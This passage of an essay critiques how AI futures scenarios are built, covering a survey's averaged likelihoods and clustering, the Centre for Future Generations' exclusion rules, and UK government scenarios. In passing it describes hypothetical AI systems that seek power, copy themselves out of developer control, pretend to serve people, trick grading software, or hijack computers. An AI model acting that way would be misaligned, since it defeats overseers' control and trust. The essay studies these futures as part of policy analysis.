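| | Moderate, competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| | Fast | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Timeline | Under 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| | 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| | Over 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Diffusion | Decentralised | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| | Multipolar (several leading companies) | 0.56 | 0.66 |
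| | Centralised | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Capability | Human-level general AI (AGI) | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Race dynamics | Arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Technical safety risk | Goal alignment failure | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| | Power-seeking | 0.84 | 0.65 |

Respondents thought a fast takeoff would be the most disruptive of the four takeoff scenarios, but they considered both moderate takeoffs more likely. They expected several companies to develop advanced AI in parallel and thought a single secretive project less likely. An arms race and power-seeking AI stand out because respondents rated both as likely and very damaging.

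The averages don't show how much respondents disagreed. A score of 0.45 for fast takeoff could mean that nearly all of them were unsure, or that half expected it and the other half dismissed it. A government would want to know which, since a split would mean that some specialists see an urgent danger.

### Why the likelihoods add up to more than one

Advanced AI can first arrive only once, so the probabilities of the three timelines should add up to about 1. The scores add up to 1.51 (0.42 + 0.66 + 0.43). The periods overlap slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the extra 0.51. The four takeoff scores add up to 1.88.

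The form itself is a more likely explanation. Respondents rated each period separately and didn't have to check the total. Someone who ticked "even chance" for all three would contribute about 1.5. On the timeline question in *Instructions*, the lowest label was "unlikely", so nobody could rate a date as very unlikely. The form also defined "over 40 years" as advanced AI arriving before 2040. This was evidently a slip, and most people probably went by the label, but it may have confused some.

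Dividing each score by the total for its parameter gives a rough correction. The timelines become 28, 44 and 28 percent, and fast takeoff falls from 45 to 24 percent. The order stays the same, but "20 to 40 years" drops from a two-thirds chance to less than an even one.

Kilian and colleagues take the scores for fast takeoff and centralised diffusion as a sign that researchers are finding flaws in the standard argument about AI risk, in which one system suddenly leaps ahead. The survey is weak evidence for this. A 45 percent chance of going from human-level AI to superintelligence within days would be alarmingly high, and even 24 percent would hardly be a rejection of the idea. One survey with its own questions also can't show much about how opinions have changed.

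### How many pairs did the assessment remove?

The next step was to combine the values in pairs. The reported total is 47 values, but the survey materials support 46. A worksheet that Kilian circulated, *AI Alternative Futures*, lists 46 values under 14 parameters. An earlier call for participants, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, mentions 13 parameters and 43 values, and one more parameter with three values would bring the total to 46.

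The number of pairs is harder to explain. The 46 values form 46 × 45 ÷ 2 = 1,035 pairs, but 54 of these combine two values of the same parameter, such as slow and fast takeoff, which leaves 981 to assess. Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after they had controlled for "redundancy and inconsistent relationships". That is 139 more than there were to assess, and a 47th value could have added at most 46.

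The missing pairs may come from three values that the paper defines in its appendix but leaves out of its 14 parameters. These are speculative routes to superintelligence: the internet becomes intelligent as a whole, networks of sensors and machines fill up with independent AI agents, or many narrow AI systems merge into one. *Definitions for Conditions* treats them as a separate parameter, and the likelihood form had a fifteenth question about them. The paper's network analysis also includes three entries for artificial superintelligence. Each of the three values can pair with all 46 others, which adds 138 pairs and brings the total to 1,119.

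That is one short of the reported figure. If this explanation is right, the researchers removed almost no pairs for being incoherent. This is an inference, because no list of removed pairs is available, but it fits their only example of an inconsistent pair, "duplicative self-referenced parameters", which seems to mean combining a parameter with itself. Excluding those pairs is part of the counting and requires no judgement about AI.

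A stricter assessment would have found contradictions. By the paper's definitions, "low" capability means that AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2022. That rules out a fast takeoff to superintelligence and both of the earlier timelines, since those timelines require AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks a person can. Excluding these three pairs would remove 2,834,352 of the 15,116,544 configurations, or almost a fifth.

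The researchers never went back to the full configurations. They worked only with pairs, treating each as a small scenario, so the figure of 15 million configurations describes the size of the field but doesn't affect the results. In a footnote they call all 15 million configurations "scenario pairs", although a configuration has 14 values and a pair has two.

### Averaging two likelihoods

Kilian and colleagues scored each pair by averaging its two likelihoods. AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53.

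This average can't be the probability that both happen. Every future with AGI and a competitive takeoff is also a future with AGI, so the combination can't be more likely than AGI. If two events have probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability of both is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, and at least *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative. The average of *a* and *b* is above the upper limit unless they are equal.

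| Combination | Average | Highest possible | If the values were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and a competitive takeoff | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| AGI and a slow takeoff | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| AGI, fast takeoff, centralised diffusion, under 20 years, arms race and power-seeking | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

The last column multiplies the likelihoods together. These parameters are clearly not independent, so the product is only for comparison. The bottom row shows that the error grows with the length of the list. A scenario should become less likely with each added detail, but an average can stay near one half however many details there are.

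Averaging causes a different problem for impact. A fast takeoff scores 0.88 and an arms race 0.86, so together they score 0.87. But a fast takeoff during an arms race could be much worse than either alone, because rival governments would have only days to respond and no reason to trust each other. The average of two scores is always halfway between them, so it can't show two dangers making each other worse or one value making another safe. Finding such interactions is a major reason to combine parameters.

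### The reply that this was never a forecast

Kilian anticipated some of these objections. He told respondents in *Instructions* that the project was "not about prediction or forecast, nor statistics", and in *Scenario Mapping* he asked them to think about plausibility more than probability. According to *AI Alternative Futures*, the ratings were meant only to place the values along a continuum of likelihood and risk.

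This is a fair answer to the complaint about totals, because several timelines can all be plausible and their degrees of plausibility need not add up to 1. It also suits a method meant for exploring possible futures.

It works less well as a defence of averaging. A story is no more plausible than its least plausible part, whatever scale the analyst uses. If a slow takeoff is fairly implausible, adding AGI doesn't make it more believable, yet averaging raises the score from 0.33 to 0.42. Giving each pair the lower of its two scores would have been just as easy and avoided this problem.

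Kilian and colleagues don't keep to the exploratory reading either, so readers who take the scores as forecasts are following their example. The labels on their rating forms had percentages attached. They also describe the 20 to 40 year timeline as having "almost 70 percent probability" and compare their results with earlier forecasting surveys.

*Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk* mentions a better option, conditional probabilities. Respondents would say, for example, how likely AGI is if takeoff is slow. If they said 30 percent, multiplying by the 0.33 for a slow takeoff would give the pair a probability of about 0.10. But while respondents rated 46 values in less than ten minutes, there are 981 pairs, and few busy researchers would answer a question about each. A workshop also has to judge all 981 pairs, although its members only need to decide whether the two values can coexist.

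### What the network analysis adds

Kilian and colleagues also looked for links between values by measuring which ratings rose and fell together. For example, people who rated fast takeoff highly tended to give a low rating to a timeline of over 40 years. Unlike the separate averages, these correlations give some indication of which beliefs people hold together.

The results for whole parameters are less informative. Kilian and colleagues averaged the ratings of all the values in each parameter and correlated the averages. They found a correlation of 0.993 between timeline and type of developer, where 1 is a perfect match. But averaging the ratings for "under 20 years", "20 to 40 years" and "over 40 years" produces a number that doesn't describe any timeline. A high average just means that a respondent gave high ratings to all three. If some people tend to give high ratings and others low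 ones, nearly every pair of parameters will look strongly related.

Such correlations show that people who expect one thing tend to expect the other, and those people could all be wrong for the same reason. The researchers suggest that the correlations show how a change in one part of the world could affect another, but the survey can't establish this.

They then treated each value as a point in a network, with links representing the correlations, and used an algorithm to find groups of densely linked values. It found two groups. One contains fast takeoff, centralised diffusion, an arms race, weak governance and a timeline under 20 years. The other contains cooperation, strong governance, multipolar and decentralised diffusion, and a timeline over 40 years.

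These groups make intuitive sense and resemble two outlooks familiar from debates about AI. Each includes competing values of the same parameter, so neither is a configuration. The first, for instance, has both a fast and a moderate takeoff. The groups could still have been a useful starting point for scenarios, since they reflect which values respondents associated with one another, but the final scenarios came mainly from a different calculation.

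### Grouping pairs by score

That calculation uses k-means clustering, a standard way to sort points into groups. Each of the 1,120 pairs is a point on a chart with impact on one axis and likelihood on the other. The analyst chooses how many groups to make, and the algorithm places that many centres on the chart. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

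Kilian and colleagues ended up with four groups. They note that the user chooses the number of groups, and that a larger number would produce many small ones. The survey therefore doesn't show that there are four main futures for AI.

The bigger difficulty is that the algorithm uses only the scores, with no information about what the pairs describe. A fast takeoff after more than 40 years has an average impact of 0.61 and a likelihood of 0.44. Decentralised AI in under 20 years has an impact of 0.59 and a likelihood of about 0.46. These dots are almost on top of each other on the chart, so k-means would very probably put them in the same group, although the two futures are decades apart.

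A cluster is therefore a set of pairs that respondents rated about equally likely and equally disruptive. Such clusters could be useful for a risk register, where an official wants to see all the severe and likely problems together. But being in the same cluster is no reason to think that the pairs could happen in the same world.

The researchers turned the clusters into futures by matching each value to the group where it scored highest, then writing a story around the result.

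### The four futures

| | Balancing Act | Accelerating Change | Shadow Intelligent Networks | Emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slow | Moderate, competitive | Unexpected, spread across networks | Fast |
| Diffusion | Decentralised | Multipolar | Multipolar, with widely distributed agents | Centralised |
| Advanced AI arrives | After about 2062 | About 2042 to 2062 | About 2042 to 2062 | Before 2042 |
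| Race dynamics | Isolation | Corporate monopoly | Corporate monopoly | Arms race |
| Region | US or EU | The West | The West | East or South Asia |
| Main danger | Misuse, especially cyberattacks | Structural change that institutions can't manage | Misaligned goals in networks of agents | Power-seeking and hidden misalignment |

In Balancing Act, countries turn inward after the Covid-19 pandemic and the big technology companies lose their lead in innovation. Online communities of researchers explore new approaches, such as quantum machine learning, but powerful AI is still decades away. Kilian and colleagues prefer this future because it is the least disruptive.

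Accelerating Change is closer to an extension of current trends. A few technology giants take over one industry after another, until companies replace nation states as the dominant power. AI changes society faster than institutions or individuals can adapt. The researchers call this one of the more plausible futures.

Shadow Intelligent Networks draws on Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", a proposal in which advanced AI consists of many specialised services rather than one general agent. In this scenario, general intelligence emerges from machines communicating with one another across smart grids and other networks. People lose control of the combined system, even though no single part of it is especially capable.

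Emergence comes closest to the classic story of an AI catastrophe. A company or secret government programme in Asia discovers how to use existing computers far more efficiently, and its AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. Governments treat AI as a strategic asset and nationalise some of the companies. The researchers judge this future somewhat unlikely but give it the highest impact rating.

The third future depends on a value that changed between the survey and the paper. Kilian and colleagues report that "AI ecology", a digital ecosystem of interacting agents that adapt and evolve, received a surprisingly high likelihood of 66 percent, and their abstract mentions confidence in "multiagent environments". But the corresponding option in *Instructions* was "high narrow", meaning AI that is human-level or better at specific tasks. The two ideas are related, since *Definitions for Conditions*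 mentioned Drexler's services and "a mix of agents". Still, a respondent could easily have expected excellent translation and coding tools without expecting them to evolve into an ecosystem.

### Can clusters give coherent scenarios?

The Accelerating Change scenario shows what can go wrong. Companies have grown more powerful than states and governments are competing for AI dominance, yet international governance and safety standards have both improved. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scenario's values are "less intuitive" and negatively correlated with its main ones, but they present this as a strength because it leads to combinations that other scenarios rarely include.

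They have a point, since one purpose of morphological analysis is to find combinations that nobody would have thought of, and this one isn't contradictory. Three or four dominant companies could agree on safety standards more easily than 50 small ones. They might also welcome strict rules that kept new competitors out.

But the scenario needs such an explanation, and the clustering can't supply one. The paper's definitions make it harder to find, because they attribute weaker safety cooperation to an increase in economic competition and allow monopolies to grow until they are "beyond the reach of government and international institutions". A workshop that considered monopoly and stronger governance together would have had to explain in writing how both could be true. Policymakers could have learned from that explanation what to look for, such as companies lobbying for their own regulation.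 Without it, a reader can't tell whether the combination is an insight or just a chance result of the arithmetic.

A smaller inconsistency concerns how AI takes off in this future. The researchers call the takeoff uncontrolled in their summary of the four scenarios, but competitive in the full description. The survey treats these as alternatives, and both had a likelihood of 0.55, so neither could be preferred on that score.

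The clustering also grouped some dangers oddly. Respondents gave an arms race a likelihood of 0.67, well above the 0.45 for a fast takeoff. But an arms race is the race dynamic only in Emergence, which the researchers consider the least likely of the four futures. A minister who set Emergence aside as improbable would also set aside one of the outcomes respondents thought most likely. The list omits an obvious scenario, an arms race with a moderate takeoff.

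None of the four futures includes international cooperation, even though it is one of the four values for race dynamics. Two of them, Accelerating Change and Shadow Intelligent Networks, share a timeline, a region and a corporate monopoly. This makes it hard to accept the claim that they "span the universe of plausible futures".

### Using ratings after the consistency check

Ratings could be more useful later in the process. A group could first discuss and decide which of the 981 pairs can coexist and record its reasons, which would eliminate contradictory configurations. It could then use the survey scores to choose which of the remaining configurations to write up. For example, it might choose some that contain an arms race because respondents considered it both likely and dangerous.

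Researchers can also fix the scenario before asking for ratings. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts considered a "business as usual" world from 2025 to 2030, in which organisations keep their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. For each risk, they estimated the probability of different levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Competitive dynamics ranked among the most severe risks, much as the arms race did in 2022. Because all the experts rated the same world, nobody had to work out afterwards which answers belonged together.

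## Which combinations did the Centre for Future Generations exclude, and were they impossible?

CFG published four rules for excluding combinations of values, along with its reasons, whereas Kilian and colleagues built scenarios without deciding which values could coexist. Readers can therefore repeat CFG's reduction from 512 configurations and check whether the excluded futures are impossible.

CFG cites the Norwegian defence scenarios as a model for its method. For those scenarios, Johansen's group removed only the combinations it considered impossible, whereas CFG also removed combinations it found implausible or irrelevant. CFG notes that combinations were often excluded for more than one of these reasons.

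### From 512 configurations to 210

The four rules, as printed, are as follows.

| Combination excluded | CFG's reason | Configurations containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment unsolved, no automated AI research | Misalignment matters less when AI is less capable | 128 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead over China, no multilateral agreement | These can't all be true while companies lead AI development | 64 |
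| Powerful open-weight models, insufficient guardrails | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy | 128 |
| Escalating US–China rivalry, no automated AI research | Governments would probably not make AI a security priority without rapid gains | 128 |

The last column adds up to 448, but some configurations break more than one rule. To count the survivors, it helps to group the parameters that share a rule:

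- Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations. With automated research, the other two can take either value, which gives four. Without it, alignment must be solved and rivalry absent, which gives one more, for a total of five.
- Front-runner, US lead and agreement also have eight combinations, and one rule removes one of them, leaving seven.
- Open weights and guardrails have four combinations, of which three remain.
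- No rule mentions economically useful agents, so both values remain.

Multiplying these gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. CFG doesn't publish a total, so this figure is calculated from its printed rules.

The rules exclude 302 of the 512 configurations, leaving 210, or 41 percent. Half of the original configurations include automated AI research, compared with 168 of the remaining 210, or 80 percent, because two of the rules exclude only futures without it.

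No rule excludes automated research without useful agents, although that pair is closer to a contradiction than any of the four printed combinations. Excluding it too would leave 126 configurations.

### From 210 configurations to ten narratives

The rules cut the number of configurations by a factor of about two and a half. CFG then reduced the rest by a factor of 21, grouping them into ten narratives by asking which "world states" policymakers most needed to see. It says it had no fixed target number, but it expected about ten narratives to suit its readers and later describes ten as the maximum.

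Its main example is the rivalry between the United States and China. CFG defined a typical case in which automated research has arrived, the American lead is narrow and there is no treaty. Of the 210 configurations, 24 fit this description, and the rivalry has escalated in 12 of them. Those 12 differ in whether alignment is solved, whether agents are economically useful, and how open weights and guardrails combine.

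CFG then asked whether such differences would change the decisions a policymaker faces. If not, it merged the variant into another scenario. It acknowledges that this lost some nuance.

Alignment is an example of how much this judgement matters. If somebody knows how to align very capable AI, the winner of an arms race might gain enormous power. Otherwise, the winner might lose control of its own systems, and both governments would have a reason to stop racing. Yet neither ending of the published arms race scenario depends on whether alignment is solved.

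### The five published scenarios

Several narratives had similar early years, so CFG gave them a shared opening and let them diverge at a later event. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | Main story | Endings | What separates the endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Training data and investment run short, and progress slows | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | Whether a breakthrough produces a powerful open-weight agent that criminals can misuse |
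| Big AI | A few American companies sell useful agents and dominate the market | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | Whether the companies use their position to put pressure on governments |
| Diplomacy | An AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control, and governments begin to cooperate | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | Whether researchers solve alignment and dozens of countries sign a treaty |
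| Arms Race | The US and China set up large state-backed AI projects | Hot War; Multipolar World | Whether a crisis over Taiwan turns into a war |
| Take-off | AI takes over most AI research, and both countries release very powerful models | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | Whether the AI systems only pretended to serve people |

In Plateau, Diplomacy and Take-off, the endings differ on at least one of the nine parameters. In Big AI and Arms Race, they differ mainly in whether companies threaten governments or whether a war breaks out. No parameter covers either of these, so two very different endings can have the same configuration.

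Silicon Blackmail has two versions. In Özcan and colleagues' version, AI companies threaten to leave Europe over data protection rules, and the EU weakens the rules. In the online version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the European Commission refuses to give in and the companies start pausing their services. These are opposite outcomes for an EU official, but the nine parameters don't distinguish them.

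### Is unsolved alignment irrelevant without automated research?

None of the four combinations CFG excluded is a logical contradiction under its own definitions. The exclusions about the front-runner and rivalry depend on beliefs about the world, while those about alignment and open weights depend on what CFG considered important.

The printed rule removes every future that has neither automated research nor solved alignment. All 42 remaining configurations without automated research therefore include a scalable alignment method, although CFG gives no reason to expect one there. If misalignment matters less without automated research, that is a reason to merge the solved and unsolved cases rather than remove the unsolved ones.

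Merging the two cases would fit the argument better. Ritchey recommends adding a value such as "not relevant" when none of a parameter's values suits a situation. Alignment would then be solved, unsolved or not relevant, and every future without automated research would take the third value. There would still be 210 configurations, but 42 of them would no longer include a breakthrough that nobody had argued for.

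The published scenarios seem to work this way. In Big AI, agents speed up AI research by 50 percent, far short of the threefold increase that counts as automation. In A Bright Winter, progress stalls before AI gets that far. Neither story includes a scalable alignment method, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude both.

The argument that alignment matters less in these futures is also open to question. In Plateau, progress slows partly because AI systems learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the task, which is a small-scale alignment failure. In Diplomacy, Nova's copies collect only about $140,000 before the authorities shut them down, but the shock changes the politics of AI worldwide. Although the story doesn't give the pace of AI research at that point, an AI agent might well cause a scandal of this size without being able to triple that pace.

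### Could there be a front-runner and a narrow American lead?

CFG assumes that a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China can't coexist unless there is a multilateral agreement. The exception makes sense because CFG counts a multilateral consortium as a developer. A consortium could be a year ahead of everyone else while American and Chinese companies remained close to each other.

CFG counts the lead as narrow when the best American developer is "less than 1 year ahead" of the best Chinese one. An American front-runner rules out a narrow lead, but the front-runner could be Chinese, and an American developer that is a year behind still meets CFG's condition. A European company could also be a year ahead of closely matched American and Chinese rivals.

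The rule therefore excludes every future in which a Chinese developer leads the world by a year without a broad treaty. CFG may not have intended this, since the word "narrow" suggests it had in mind a small American lead rather than the US being behind. Only a belief that no Chinese developer will get that far ahead could justify the exclusion. That belief was reasonable for the near future when CFG wrote the rule, and CFG does say that the combination can't be true "at the moment". However, several of the scenarios run to 2032.

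None of the ten endings has China in the lead. The closest is Arms Race, in which China steals model weights and catches up with the United States by June 2027, then falls somewhat behind again. European officials would presumably want to think about a Chinese lead, which would affect whose systems their companies used and whose export controls they had to worry about.

The explanation printed with the rule also reverses the definition in CFG's parameter table by describing a narrow margin as the US being *at least* a year ahead. With that meaning, the combination would be even easier to achieve, because one American company would only need to be a year ahead of everyone else. The rule would then exclude the most straightforward kind of American dominance.

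Giving this parameter three values (the US at least a year ahead, China at least a year ahead, or neither) would avoid the confusion and increase the number of configurations from 512 to 768. An analyst who considered a large Chinese lead too unlikely could still exclude it, but would have to do so explicitly.

### Which open-weight futures did CFG mean to exclude?

The mismatch between rule and explanation is more serious for open weights. CFG says it left out powerful open-weight models *without* large-scale misuse. It considered this combination possible and didn't call it unlikely, but it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. The printed rule instead excludes open-weight models with *insufficient* guardrails, which is roughly the case CFG wanted to keep.

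The printed rule is probably a mistake, because the published stories match the explanation instead. In Take-off, terrorists use an unguarded copy of an open Chinese model, along with a biological design tool, to create and release a virus. That story combines powerful open weights with inadequate guardrails, so the printed rule would exclude one of the five scenarios.

Counting the configurations doesn't expose the mistake, because both versions of the rule leave 210, including 70 with powerful open-weight models. Guardrails are sufficient in all 70 under the printed rule but insufficient in all 70 under the explanation.

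Reversing the printed value would still not quite express what CFG meant. Its guardrails parameter covers closed frontier models and biological design tools, so it can be "yes" while criminals do great damage with an open model. Decentralised Mayhem may be such a case. A research collective breaks the safeguards of an open-weight model and hackers use the result to attack companies and local governments, but the story doesn't mention closed models failing. If the closed models' guardrails held, the corrected rule would exclude this ending too. The map would need a separate parameter for whether large-scale misuse occurs.

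CFG deserves credit for admitting that it excluded a combination it could have kept. But Ritchey describes a better approach, which is to keep the pair in the model with a note, for example that it is possible but very expensive. CFG could have kept the combination visible with the note "possible, but we did not write a scenario about it". That would have been useful to an official considering a ban on open weights, who needs to know what the ban might give up as well as what it might prevent.

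A Bright Winter gives some idea of that. Open models keep prices low, and nobody uses AI to create a new bioweapon. It is unclear from the story whether any of those models exceeds the threshold of 10^27 floating-point operations, but if one does, the story may even be an example of the combination CFG says it left out.

### Would governments race without automated research?

CFG calls an arms race without automated research unrealistic, and two of the scenarios are consistent with this. In Plateau, talk of an arms race fades once defence analysts decide that AI won't give either side a decisive advantage. In Big AI, China invests heavily but stops short of a full race because AI agents are not yet militarily decisive.

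In the Arms Race scenario, however, rivalry helps to bring about the automation of AI research that was supposed to be its precondition. In mid-2026, a leading American company shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The model's hacking ability prompts the President to start a secret project with the country's three leading AI companies, and China forms a national consortium soon afterwards. According to CFG's notes on the scenario, a state-backed training run then produces a "noticeable leap" in the automation of AI research.

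Both parameters are "yes" by the end of the story, so the scenario follows the rule, but it weakens the reason for the rule. If governments can start racing because AI is useful for hacking, they could also start racing and then find that automated research never arrives. They might spend more if they believed it was close. The definition of rivalry is also fairly easy to meet, since each side only has to invest over $10 billion with the aim of gaining a decisive advantage over the other.

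The combination may well be less likely than its alternatives, but that is a weak reason to exclude a quarter of the original field. Ritchey would mark a pair that is merely unlikely or far-fetched as a boundary case and keep it in the model. Keeping this pair would also have given governments a scenario in which they spend heavily on a race and never get the benefit they expected.

### What experts and events changed

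CFG consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, in a process partly based on the Delphi method, which collects expert opinions over several rounds. To avoid commercial influence, it didn't invite anyone with a direct industry affiliation. The group covered subjects such as AI forecasting, Chinese AI policy, American national security and biological risks.

They received a first draft in September 2024 and took part in structured sessions in November. CFG asked them whether the scenarios were plausible, what was missing and whether the main actors behaved realistically. It hoped they would notice plausible futures it had overlooked, but it describes them as commenting on drafts of the stories, not on the pairs it had already excluded. Criticising a written story is much easier than noticing that a whole class of futures is missing, especially one as specific as a large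 Chinese lead without a treaty.

The feedback did change Arms Race. CFG had assumed that state-backed competition would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers suggested that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long period of division. CFG kept both possibilities as separate endings, Hot War and Multipolar World. This was an improvement, because a government would prepare differently for a war than for a decade of mistrust. However, the new ending came from a discussion of how states behave, not from a configuration that the first draft had missed.

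CFG introduced an updated ending to Take-off after the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open-weight models. It took these models as a sign that the American lead might shrink and that automated research might spread across many developers. In the published text, this wider spread is already part of the main story that leads to both endings, where the American company FrontierAI and its Chinese rival UnboundAI both release powerful open models.

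The two changes did not receive the same scrutiny. CFG acknowledges that it considered DeepSeek's release only in its final review rounds, without structured outside feedback. It doesn't report revisiting its exclusion rules, although a shrinking American lead was a good reason to reconsider the rule that excludes a Chinese front-runner.

### Nine parameters presented as two

The Centre for Future Generations's online version introduces the five scenarios as "based on two key variables", so most readers will see these before the nine parameters. The variables are whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether development is concentrated under a single dominant actor or spread across several. They match the speed and concentration axes in the chart by Özcan and colleagues. The page then mentions that the underlying framework has more factors, and it links to the methodology.

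Outside summaries can easily omit that qualification. Wolf (2025), in *Advanced AI Futures*, also says that the scenarios are based on two variables and doesn't mention the other parameters or the exclusion rules. Someone who knew the project only from this summary would think it was an ordinary two-axis grid.

The grid doesn't fit the scenarios very well. Two variables with two values each have only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. If "centralised" means a single dominant actor, none of the five qualifies, since even Big AI has between three and five leading companies. Wolf describes the centralised side as development "under a few actors", which at least Big AI would fit.

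Diplomacy and Arms Race diverge because governments cooperate in the first and compete in the second, which neither of the two variables measures. In both, CFG assumes that the largest training run initially grows 3.25 times a year and that the automation of research follows the same path until 2027. Both also begin with three leading American developers. The variables roughly describe a finished set of stories, but they can't explain why CFG chose these five.

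### No likelihoods, and a pragmatic defence

CFG chose not to give likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to consider each future, and the decisions that could lead to it, without focusing on which was most probable. This is sensible for a planning exercise. A minister told that Hot War had a 4 percent chance might stop reading, even though a 4 percent chance of such a war would justify extensive preparation.

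But judgements of likelihood had already influenced the set. The rivalry rule excludes futures because the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) thought them improbable, and readers can't tell how improbable. CFG also lists "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" among the key takeaways of its online version. It argues for this separately, saying that existing AI can already transform work and culture. The scenarios can't provide further support, because CFG chose them partly to be thought-provoking, which favours disruptive futures.

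CFG defends its overall method as pragmatic. It describes the approach as blended rather than an academic framework, and warns that it may not suit other studies. It also cites a literature review which found that foresight practitioners working on technology policy often put practical usefulness ahead of methodological purity. Policymakers would not read 210 scenarios, and no formal rule could have reduced them to ten, so someone had to judge which futures were worth writing up as stories.

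This defence justifies the grouping and the omission of futures that CFG openly calls less relevant. It doesn't justify a rule that excludes the opposite of what its explanation describes, or a definition that changes between a table and the text. CFG calls its account a "transparent record" meant to help others who work on similar projects, but anyone who copied the four rules into a spreadsheet would exclude Take-off, as well as every future in which alignment remains unsolved and AI research isn't automated.

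## How does the UK government choose among combinations?

CFG published its exclusion rules, so readers can check them. Officials at the Government Office for Science also ruled out combinations for their first set of AI scenarios, but published only how many were left. They do not report ruling out any combinations for the second set.

The Government Office for Science developed the first set in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. The report's cover is dated January 2024, but the office later said it published the report in April 2025. The contents page of the 2026 PDF has "April 2024", which is evidently a mistake. The second set came out on 15 June 2026.

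### From 32 combinations to five

Over 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed to the 2023 set through workshops and peer review. They worked quickly because of the summit, and the office warns that they may have missed some evidence or perspectives. For each of the five uncertainties, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

| Uncertainty | Lower outcome | Higher outcome |
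|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and responds to prompts under human oversight | Early general AI sets its own goals, improves itself and acts in the physical world |
| Access | Big technology companies own most systems and control who uses them | Start-ups and open-source developers have a larger share, and more people run models locally |
| Safety | Safety work falls behind, and AI runs some critical systems anyway | Safety measures keep pace, and people can interpret the models |
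| Use | AI has a smaller part in daily life, and few AI products are attractive | AI is part of many daily activities, and businesses develop attractive products |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and regulate in different directions | Countries share resources and align their rules |

The outcomes form 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that were "particularly implausible or incoherent", which left 13. Experts then voted to help identify five of these that were diverse and interesting enough to become scenarios.

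The office explicitly chose to leave out any largely benign future, because the scenarios assume no new UK policy and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require some. Its scores for the five scenarios follow.

| Uncertainty | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
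| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers overtake the big laboratories by linking several narrow systems into autonomous agents. The laboratories catch up within weeks, but by then some agents have hijacked other people's computers to finish their tasks, and criminals have the tools too. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, technology companies control capable but specialised systems that cause job losses. In AI "Wild West", so many people and governments run their own moderately capable systems that the authorities can't keep up with misuse.

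Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge describes a society that quickly comes to rely on very general systems, one of which may be too general for anyone to test across all its uses. In AI Disappoints, progress is slower than many people expected and investors start looking for the next big development.

### Which combinations did the experts rule out?

The methodology chapter of the online edition doesn't list the 19 rejected combinations, the 13 on the shortlist or any exclusion rules. But elsewhere in that edition, the Government Office for Science gives examples of outcomes that experts considered "most strongly coherent" with each other. The experts linked higher capability with controlled access because they expected very capable systems to need a lot of data and computing power, which big companies have. They linked higher use with more safety because people are more willing to use systems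 they trust.

The five axes give 40 pairs of outcomes to judge, and the examples cover 14 of them. The examples describe tendencies and don't rule out any combination. For instance, less safety appears as a good match for both lower and higher capability. The AI Disappoints scenario contains none of the 14 pairs, unless its middle score for cooperation counts as high, but it was still one of the final five scenarios.

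Readers can recover some of the missing judgements from the scores. If 1 and 2 stand for the lower outcome and 4 and 5 for the higher, the five scenarios together contain 24 of the 40 pairs, so the experts can't have ruled those out. They called five of the other 16 coherent. That leaves 11 pairs that they might have considered impossible or simply not picked, including open access with more safety and higher capability with higher cooperation.

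The number of surviving combinations, 13, isn't enough to determine which rules were used. Either of the following sets of rules would leave exactly 13 and allow all five published scenarios.

| One possible set of exclusions | Another possible set |
|---|---|
| Lower capability with higher use | Lower capability with higher use |
| Higher use with open access | Lower capability with higher cooperation |
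| Open access with higher cooperation | Open access with higher cooperation |
| Higher cooperation with less safety | Open access with more safety |

Both sets are illustrations, and the experts may have used neither. Under the first, a world of open models can be safe only if AI use and global cooperation are both low, and under the second it can't be safe at all. An official working on a policy for open models would want to know which set is closer to what the experts believed.

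### Open Frontier, from scores to story

The Government Office for Science worked on the 2026 edition with the government's AI Security Institute and technology department. Staff from 13 departments and other government bodies contributed to workshops. The 16 named outside experts include people from Google DeepMind and IBM, whereas CFG had invited nobody with a direct industry affiliation.

The office says it used the same method as before, but the elimination and vote it describes are from 2023. It reports reviewing the uncertainties, rewriting the evidence, updating the axes and testing the finished scenarios with experts. It doesn't mention a new shortlist. The office therefore seems to have chosen the 2026 scenarios mostly by revising the previous five.

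Six axes with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, and five scenarios are about 8 percent of those. Counting all five scores on each axis gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and five scenarios are 0.03 percent of those. The second count is less meaningful because the office defines only the ends of each scale.

Open Frontier has the scores 1, 5, 2, 3, 3 and 2.

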